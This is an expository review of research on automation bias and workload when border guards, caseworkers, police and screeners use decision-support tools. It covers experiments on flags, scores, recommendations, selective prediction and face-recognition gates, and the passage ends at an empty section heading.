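# Automation bias and workload when front-line officers use automated decision-support tools

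## What the tools do and how deference and workload are measured

Front-line officers are public employees who decide individual cases. They include border guards who admit or stop travellers, caseworkers who grant or refuse visas or asylum claims, police officers who judge how much danger a victim of violence is in, and hotline screeners who decide whether a call about a child needs an investigation. Many now use a decision-support tool, which is software that gives the officer some result about the case while the officer formally makes the decision. The tool's output is whatever it shows about the case.

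Researchers ask how often officers follow outputs they should reject, while agencies more often ask whether the tool saves time. The two questions are hard to separate because officers must spend time checking outputs to catch the wrong ones, which reduces the time the tool saves.

### Five kinds of output

A flag is a warning on a case, such as a notice to a border guard that a scanned passport's number is on a list of stolen documents. Most travellers trigger no flag, and the guard is likely to take that as a sign that nothing is wrong. A score places the case on a scale. For example, a screener who takes a call about a neglected toddler sees 17 out of 20 beside the family's name. A match links two records to one person, as when a camera compares the face at the gate with the photograph in the passport. A recommendation names a decision, such as "refuse" or "release". A summary shortens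 a text, so that a caseworker who opens an asylum file finds one page instead of a ninety-page interview transcript.

Some outputs are much harder for an officer to check than others. A second database query may settle a stolen-passport flag. A score combines many facts, so the officer has no single one to look up, and fully checking a summary requires reading the original document. The time and effort a check takes is the verification cost. The form of the output may also affect how readily people follow it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses at length a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reported that people defer more to aids that name a specific action than to aids that only support the analysis.

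Some tools triage cases, sorting them by expected complexity or risk before an officer examines them. Triage can determine how much time a case gets and how suspicious the officer is at the start. At a border, it may send a traveller to secondary inspection, a longer examination after the first check.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the case file

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, over evidence that contradicts it. An officer who acts on a wrong output, for instance by detaining a traveller because of a false match, makes a commission error. An officer who misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as a crudely altered visa, makes an omission error. Either mistake counts as automation bias only if the officer had access to evidence that could have exposed it.

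The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated cockpit. One engine was on fire, and an automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the other. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% complied, although the instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Both figures matter, because some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated advice.

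Skitka applied the same logic to routine monitoring in *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. They pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

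Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the same gauges without it. They also followed on average 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it worked.

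Skitka's other measurements complicate the usual explanations. The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they did not have blind faith in it. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. The aided and unaided groups found the task equally difficult and reported equal effort, so the aid did not make the work feel lighter. The aided students also tracked the target no better, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve their tracking.

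In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Neither kind of error fell when students worked with a second crew member, were told they must verify the aid's directives, or saw the word "Verify" on the display. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were undergraduates doing a simplified task, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to trained officers. The finding that a simple instruction to check did not help is harder to dismiss, because agencies often rely on such instructions.

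Human-factors researchers used a related term, complacency, for operators who monitor an automated system less closely and so detect fewer of its malfunctions than they would under manual control. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both arise from too much trust in the system and from shared mechanisms of attention and decision. An operator with several tasks pays less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. On this account, workload and time pressure contribute to automation bias, but they cannot fully explain it, because later research also found it in people with only one task, such as reading a scan. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, links these cases to the difficulty of verifying the output. A caseworker reviewing a single asylum file probably resembles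 the scan reader more than a pilot handling several tasks at once.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Skitka asked whether people who obey a wrong instruction never look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. Building on that question, Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow the output without consulting evidence within reach, and strong when they follow it after attending to that evidence.

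They illustrate weak bias with an experiment on electronic prescribing, in which 120 final-year medical students made more omission and commission errors when the software's advice was wrong, partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Their example of strong bias is a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Those 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, are cases of harmful deference, in which a person follows a wrong output in a case they would have decided correctly unaided.

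One objection is that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be rational to defer to a system with a good record, and the pathology study did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when reliance exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. This seems right for a series of decisions but less convincing for a single one, since any one of the 38 bad switches may have been reasonable given what the expert knew at the time. Stronger support for their view comes from a trust game in which players first judged for themselves whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated anyway without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Labelling the advice as a human expert's had no significant effect.

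Not all deference is bias on this account. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude operators for whom checking was an unreasonable burden, because evidence in the system that nobody has time to open is not really accessible. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many respondents doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. These distinctions don't help a traveller whom a guard wrongly turns back, but they do affect the choice of remedy. A course on automation bias will do little for an officer who has four minutes per file, or who expects blame only when she departs from the tool's output.

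Officers can also rely too little on a tool. They show algorithm aversion when they reject outputs that are better than their own judgement, often after seeing the system fail. They show selective adherence when they follow outputs mainly if those fit what they already believe, including stereotypes. An office can have all of these problems at once, with different officers or different kinds of case.

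### Why a high agreement rate does not prove bias

In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, the most common measure of automation bias was agreement with incorrect recommendations. Some researchers counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI. Others used the "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a doctor first puts a risk at 40%, sees an output of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. Asking people their opinion of the tool is a poor substitute for these measures. In one of the reviewed studies, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it.

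These measures of error require knowing which outputs were wrong, and the measures of change also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the output. Agencies often have only the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the officer's decision matches the output, and the override rate, which is the share in which the recorded decision departs from it. A high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping, as the invented example below shows, although journalists and auditors tend to read it that way.

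Suppose that officers decide 200 yes-or-no cases and that the tool is right in 180 of them.

| Cases | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (180) | 144 | 174 |
| Tool wrong (20) | 16 | 8 |
| All (200) | 160 | 182 |

With the tool, officers' accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. They match its output in 186 of 200 cases, an agreement rate of 93%. Both are right in 174 of those cases and both are wrong in 12. But in the 20 cases where the tool is wrong, officers' errors rise from 4 to 12. They would have got at most four of those 12 wrong without the tool, so at least eight are cases of harmful deference.

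Another office might have a tool that is right in 186 cases out of 200 and officers who decide every case correctly. They accept the 186 right outputs and override the 14 wrong ones, so their agreement rate is also 93%, even though they make no errors. The rate cannot distinguish the two offices. A low rate is no more informative, since officers may be catching a bad tool's mistakes or rejecting a good tool's advice.

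The accuracy figures do not settle whether the office in the table should keep its tool. The tool produces 22 more correct decisions, but it helps some people and harms others. Someone with a sound asylum claim does not benefit from the average improvement if the caseworker would have accepted the claim unaided but refuses it when using the tool. The type of error also matters, because detaining a person without cause does a different kind of harm from missing a forged visa.

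Real figures for the table are hard to collect, partly because nobody ever establishes the right answer for many asylum claims. Omission errors are especially hard to find in agency records, because when an officer passes a case that the tool did not flag, there is no override to count. Officers' unaided performance may also change over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If officers' skills decline in a similar way, a comparison with their unaided work a year into deployment will overstate the tool's benefit.

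### The time a tool saves and the time it takes

Claims about workload usually start from the task that the tool shortens. The officer's day also contains work that the tool adds. A fuller sum, as an average per case, is:

**Time with the tool = shortened task + checking + (override rate × override paperwork) + extra cases generated**

Override paperwork is the work an officer must do to depart from the tool's output, such as writing a justification or finding a supervisor to sign it. Extra cases are cases that would not exist without the tool. If a new flag sends one more traveller in fifty to a 25-minute secondary inspection, it adds half a minute to the average time per traveller.

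In this example, again with invented numbers, a tool cuts a 20-minute task to 12 minutes. The officer spends three minutes checking each output and overrides one case in ten. Each override takes ten minutes, which adds an average of one minute per case. With no extra cases, the total is 16 minutes, a saving of a fifth. But if a proper check, one that would reveal a wrong output, takes eight minutes, the total is 21 minutes, which is longer than the task took without the tool. The tool saves time only if checking takes less than seven minutes.

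Managers rarely see this calculation from the officer's side. At 20 minutes a case, an officer can complete 24 cases in an eight-hour day. If a pilot project reports 16 minutes, the obvious new target is 30. An officer who does the eight-minute check on all 30 needs ten and a half hours. To meet the target, she must check each case less thoroughly or check only some cases, and the time statistics will not show whether she is doing that or working more efficiently. If she stops checking altogether, and so never overrides the tool, each case takes 12 minutes.

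The effort of checking a tool's output connects workload with automation bias, because skipping the check saves time on every case and does damage only when the output is wrong. Experiments suggest that this effort affects how people check. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found the link stated in their title, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. A study of staff selection in Romeo and Conti's review found that people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

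Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In the pathology study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, experts under time pressure did not follow bad advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. Giving officers more time may therefore make errors from wrong deference smaller but not less frequent. It also does not make the underlying evidence easier to access.

Most of the proposed remedies make decisions take longer. Bengio and colleagues mention designs that make users think slowly before they accept a suggestion, greater accountability for decisions, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff over-rely on AI. The evidence for accountability is mixed. In the staff-selection study, a warning that the AI could err led people to check more, but emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect. Forced deliberation has better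 support. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw the recommendation with an explanation, but they found the designs more demanding and preferred those that showed the answer immediately.

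## Experiments that give officials correct and incorrect advice

Researchers can most easily know which outputs are wrong by planting the errors themselves. Many experiments do this with vignettes, which are short invented or adapted cases. Participants see the same case with advice from an algorithm, advice from a human expert or no advice, and some of the advice is wrong. The cases without advice show how often people err unaided. Comparing the algorithm's advice with the human expert's shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to anyone who sounds authoritative. Few experiments include every version, and the missing one usually limits what researchers can conclude.

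### Advice about teachers, escape routes and aircraft

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about schoolteachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

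Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias. Their comparison shows that the algorithm did not sway participants more than a human expert did. But participants could have followed wrong advice from both sources equally, which would also produce no difference. The result may also depend on the task, since Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game in which players deferred to an AI but not to a human expert.

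The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Some officials may also have recognised what the survey was testing and answered carefully, which is hard to tell apart from having given up a stereotype.

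Police officers' professional judgement similarly influenced how they used advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch officers three online scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer received a dispatch report with a request to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes, and the officer chose between two locations. The system's recommendation either fitted or contradicted officers' professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation.

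Across 294 observations, officers trusted and followed the recommendations that fitted their intuition. Short explanations, in everyday language, of why the system recommended one location over the other had no effect on trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias (accepting information that supports what they already think) rather than automation bias.

An officer who judges recommendations by her own experience will reject bad ones that contradict it, but she will also accept bad ones that fit it and reject good ones that don't. The experiment can't show how often she would make either mistake, because it sorted recommendations by whether they matched professional judgement, not by whether they were correct. Following a recommendation that matches her judgement is also weak evidence of influence, since she might have picked that location anyway.

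Identifying an aircraft has a right answer, so researchers can count errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave an answer, saw advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. A control condition offered no advice. The error count covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

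Members of the public switched to match wrong advice in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 3.9% for cadets. Both rates are out of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a model to only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. It predicted that the public would follow wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

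The study suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but its design cannot establish this. Skill at the task may also have contributed. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap remains after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In addition, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had had more time to become familiar with AI.

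Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, which fits the Dutch results. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public reacted about equally to both descriptions. Giving more weight to well-tested tools would help an officer if her agency described its tools accurately.

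Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of rounds for both groups. This figure is hard to believe, because only about half of the advice was correct and participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many cases in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

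### When correcting the tool takes effort

The cadets could reject advice simply by keeping their first answer. Officials often have to do more to reject it, such as find the right information or write a justification. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of this extra work in the 2,784-person experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results contained an error. All the workers could mark a suggestion as incorrect, but half then had to supply the correct value.

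Workers who had to supply a value missed more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

An agency that requires a written reason for every override might see the same pattern, with fewer overrides of both kinds, justified and needless. The net effect depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it errs in one case in twenty, preventing needless overrides in the other nineteen could raise overall accuracy, even if officers correct fewer of the tool's mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that finding an error creates no extra work for the person who finds it, though the agency would have to pay for the second group's time.

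A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, though it may have been too small. Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. Performance was more clearly associated with workers' attitudes to AI. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with more negative views of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

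Some errors were also much harder to catch. Workers corrected 82% of suggestions with mistakes such as confused digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. A caseworker may likewise notice a wrong date in a summary but not notice that a legally decisive fact is missing. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed the work overall.

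### Experts at their own kind of task

Results from online workers reading emissions tables may not apply to trained officers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why some studies find automation bias and others do not. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of those that found it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks that did not match their work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field.

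This pattern suggests that bias decreases when experts do familiar work, but the evidence is limited. There are few studies, and the breakdown is inconsistent, since five, two and three add up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias arose because participants had no incentive to review the output properly. The failure of the bonus in the emissions experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Experts may instead know more that helps them recognize a wrong output.

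The studies also asked for different kinds of judgement. Most of those that found bias asked for forecasts, which people tend to find harder than judgements about the present. Officers who assess whether a visitor will overstay a visa or a violent partner will attack again are also forecasting, so the more reassuring results may not apply to them.

Experts can follow bad advice even on familiar tasks. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which most of them regularly treat. The clinicians chose treatments for each patient, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The researchers focused on conditions for which an AI system's prediction was potentially harmful, and nearly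 nine in ten of these predictions were wrong. The clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the system's predictions.

### Deciding first, explanations and silence

Romeo and Conti's review supported making people decide before they see the output. Ziadeh and Knoche similarly cite studies in which people relied more on AI when a recommendation appeared before they had formed a hypothesis. When people formed one first, they could use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, so its error rates may understate how often people err when an output is on the screen from the start.

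Deciding before seeing a tool's advice uses up much of the time the tool is meant to save. If a caseworker reads the full transcript before opening the summary, the summary may improve her decision but will not speed it up. The Dutch police results also suggest that an officer who has already reached a view may dismiss good advice that contradicts it. Deciding first is also of limited use with triage, which happens before the officer opens the case.

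The evidence for explanations is less consistent. Explanations did not change trust among the Dutch officers. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a predictive-policing experiment that compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay users. The combined form increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not lead to better decisions. No form brought trust into line with what the system deserved. Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

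Explanations take time and effort to read. Ziadeh and Knoche found that explanations presenting evidence against a recommendation made users consider the recommendation for longer in some studies but only added mental work in others. An explanation probably helps most when it gives the officer something she can check. If a visa tool lists a past overstay as its reason, she can look for the entry and exit records. A chart showing how the tool weighted twelve factors gives her much less to compare with the file.

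Another option is selective prediction, in which the tool withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some of them. The second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each potentially harmful prediction. Before they began, these clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message to mean only that the model provided no prediction. All the clinicians had first treated three cases without AI as a baseline.

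| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Potentially harmful prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the tool withheld the harmful predictions, unneeded treatments returned to roughly their baseline level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. The rise in missed treatments from a baseline of 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken silence about a condition to mean the patient did not have it, despite the instruction, or they may have focused on the conditions with predictions. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool withheld predictions, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale compared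 with 1.17 without AI.

Experience with decision-support tools might reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 points among those who had not. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

The experiment tested silence under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A deployed tool has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, so it will still show some incorrect predictions. If a border scanner reports on a passport's number and chip but withholds its result on the photograph, a guard might assume that the photograph is fine. An agency would need to weigh the false alarms that silence prevents against the problems that guards would miss.

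### What a vignette leaves out

These experiments were short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and the clinicians' invitation described a survey of about 20 minutes. An officer, by contrast, may see outputs on every file for years. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of her cases comes with one. This effect is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, but an experiment with ten cases could not detect such a change.

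Experimenters also plant errors far more often than a useful tool would make them. About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, as were four of the seven suggestions in the emissions task. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose tool has been right for the past 200 cases may therefore be less alert than a participant who has just seen several mistakes.

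*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes earlier research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance on the tool. An officer at work can face all of these at once, so vignettes could overstate or understate how often she follows wrong outputs. The error rates found in vignettes are therefore a poor forecast for any particular office.

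Vignettes also make the evidence easy to consult. In practice, an officer may have to search another database, find an interpreter or wait for a paper file while other people wait in the queue. Participants in the West Point experiment answered against a countdown, but none had a daily target or had to choose between checking one case properly and finishing another. A trial with working child-protection screeners comes closer to those conditions.

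## Face recognition as an aid to identity checks

An officer who supervises automated passport gates can see on her screen the same two pictures the software compares, the traveller's live face and the passport photograph. She can compare them in a few seconds, which is much quicker than rereading an asylum interview. But most people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and seeing the software's answer changes their own answers.

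### Supervising the gates

The software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the pictures as the same person. Lowering the threshold admits more impostors (people travelling on someone else's passport), while raising it stops more genuine travellers. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, describe an operator whose screen shows how well each face matches and warns her of possible mismatches. She handles travellers the system can't resolve and is supposed to overrule it when it stops a genuine traveller or accepts an impostor. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, expects one operator to watch up to seven gates at once.

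The gate performs one-to-one matching, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. A one-to-many search compares one picture with a database and returns a ranked list of the closest faces. Passport offices use such searches to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name, and police use them to identify suspects from camera footage. The search is designed to return lookalikes, and the right person may not be among them.

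*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who checked an average of 60 of these lists a day at work made errors on about half the lists in a test, no better than untrained students. On a test modelled on the same work, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores of 46% for students, 69% for forensic face examiners and 76% for seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Doing the job every day evidently does not make officers as skilled as the examiners or super-recognisers.

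The rarity of impostors at gates adds to the difficulty. Frontex projected that gates would wrongly accept 0.1% of impostors and wrongly reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor, then among ten million travellers the gates would accept one impostor and stop between 500,000 and a million genuine travellers. An operator could work for years without seeing an impostor whom the gate had accepted, and nearly everyone the gate stopped would be genuine. She would have good reason to expect any two pictures to show the same person. In practice, gates have been less accurate than these projections. Fysh and Bindemann cite British reports of gates that rejected large numbers of genuine travellers and accepted some people who were glaring mismatches, including men accepted as women.

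People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants missed about 25% of mismatches when these made up half of all face pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Later research found the same effect in professionals. An impostor may also resemble the passport's owner, as when Shamima Begum left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport.

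### What a wrong label does

Fysh and Bindemann tested whether people can judge faces independently of a label on the screen. In each of three experiments, 30 undergraduates at the University of Kent compared 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed different people. The labels were "same" in green, "different" in red and "unresolved" in yellow. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. None of the participants was a working officer.

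The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows the share of pairs each group judged correctly.

| Instruction and pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
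| Check carefully, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels did worse with wrong labels than with right ones, and the drop was larger among those who were checking carefully. When two different people were labelled "same", accuracy was 21 percentage points lower than for unresolved pairs, while a correct "different" label raised it by only one point. At a gate, a wrong "same" label means that the system has accepted an impostor, which is the error an operator most needs to catch.

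The third experiment gave students more reason to trust the labels. All the labels were correct for the first 140 pairs, and students received feedback on every answer for the first 70. In the final 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones when the faces matched, and 39 points lower when they didn't. The 39-point figure is imprecise because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that block. But the direction fits the earlier finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system has been consistently accurate.

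The students rejected many correct labels, perhaps because a quarter of the "same" and "different" labels in the first two experiments were wrong. A system with that error rate would be too inaccurate to use at a border, so later researchers tested better ones.

### Worse than the system alone

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a simulated system. They based its answers on a real face-recognition network and added some errors for participants to catch. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reanalysed data from 101 of those participants, all novices. Participants averaged 76% accuracy alone and 85% with the system's answers, but the system was right 97.6% of the time, with two errors in 84 pairs. To score 85%, the average participant must have overturned at least ten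 correct answers.

The 2024 experiment used an easier test and 160 American adults from an online platform, again not officers. Each judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38. The researchers told participants the system was 95% accurate. Average accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the system, still below the system's own accuracy. The published averages imply that a typical participant corrected 1.1 of the system's two errors and overturned 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

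Before the second half, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points for those who trusted it and 6.25 for those who did not. But those who trusted it lost more accuracy on the pairs that the system got wrong. Without assistance, both groups judged about 78% of these difficult pairs correctly. With the system's wrong answer on the screen, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not. This comparison was exploratory, and each person saw only two such errors.

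Trust also grew with use. Of the 30 participants who initially doubted the system, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. Carragher and colleagues suggest that professionals who use face recognition regularly may trust it more than their participants did. If so, experienced officers might overrule the system less often, whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Showing a score or a verdict

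Mueller and colleagues made the task more like the one at a real gate. Only 16 of their 160 pairs (10%) were mismatches, and the faces reflected London's ethnic mix. They used the actual output of a system that made no mistakes on these pairs. The pairs were hard for people, with 30 pilot participants averaging 64%.

The main participants were adults in London who were recruited online and did not have to work in policing or border control. They judged each pair first without help and then with the system's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were told that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests and that about a tenth of the pairs were mismatches.

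Both kinds of output improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. Nobody scored 100%, although anyone who accepted every answer from the tool would have. The group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "match" whatever the faces looked like, and so missed more mismatches. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs. It also affected the answers people gave before seeing the verdict on a pair, so making officers decide first may not fully protect them from the influence of a long run of "match" verdicts.

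Seeing the score also helped people judge how far to rely on the system. They changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, while people who saw only verdicts changed theirs by similar amounts however close the score was.

Mueller and colleagues recommend showing operators the score, and the evidence supports this with some reservations. The two groups took part in consecutive studies, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. A third group of 111 people, who had no system, leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that saw verdicts. The score may therefore have reduced a bias that rare mismatches produce even without a system, which would still make it useful. The system made no errors, so the experiment could not test whether a score helps people catch them. A score would probably help with errors near the threshold but could make errors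 far from it more persuasive.

### Scores and criminal records in a list of candidates

In a one-to-many search, a score can draw attention to one face before an officer has compared them all. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, recruited 149 American adults from an online platform, who were members of the public rather than police officers or trained examiners. In each of two invented investigations, the participants compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the perpetrator.

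In one study, researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the perpetrator, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 participants who chose someone, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84.

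In the other experiment, the researchers randomly attached a biographical detail to each candidate. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51.2% picked the man who supposedly had committed similar crimes, 26.2% picked the one who supposedly had been in prison at the time of the crime, and 22.6% picked the one who supposedly had served in the military. An irrelevant criminal record thus affected whom people identified, although a numerical score had not.

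Stewart and Kukucka describe both results as evidence of bias, but the first shows a change in perceived similarity rather than in decisions. The comparison between scores and biographies is also uncertain because all the faces in the scores task were white and all those in the biography task were Black. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to identify faces of another race. Many participants also paid little attention, since only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read.

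However, a candidate's rank can influence professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. The proposed remedy is to hide scores and shuffle candidates until the examiner has recorded a decision. This conflicts with the advice to show gate operators a score, but the tasks differ. A score for a single pair can alert the operator to an uncertain result, whereas scores in a list also steer the reviewer towards a particular face.

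### More accurate on average, but with no check

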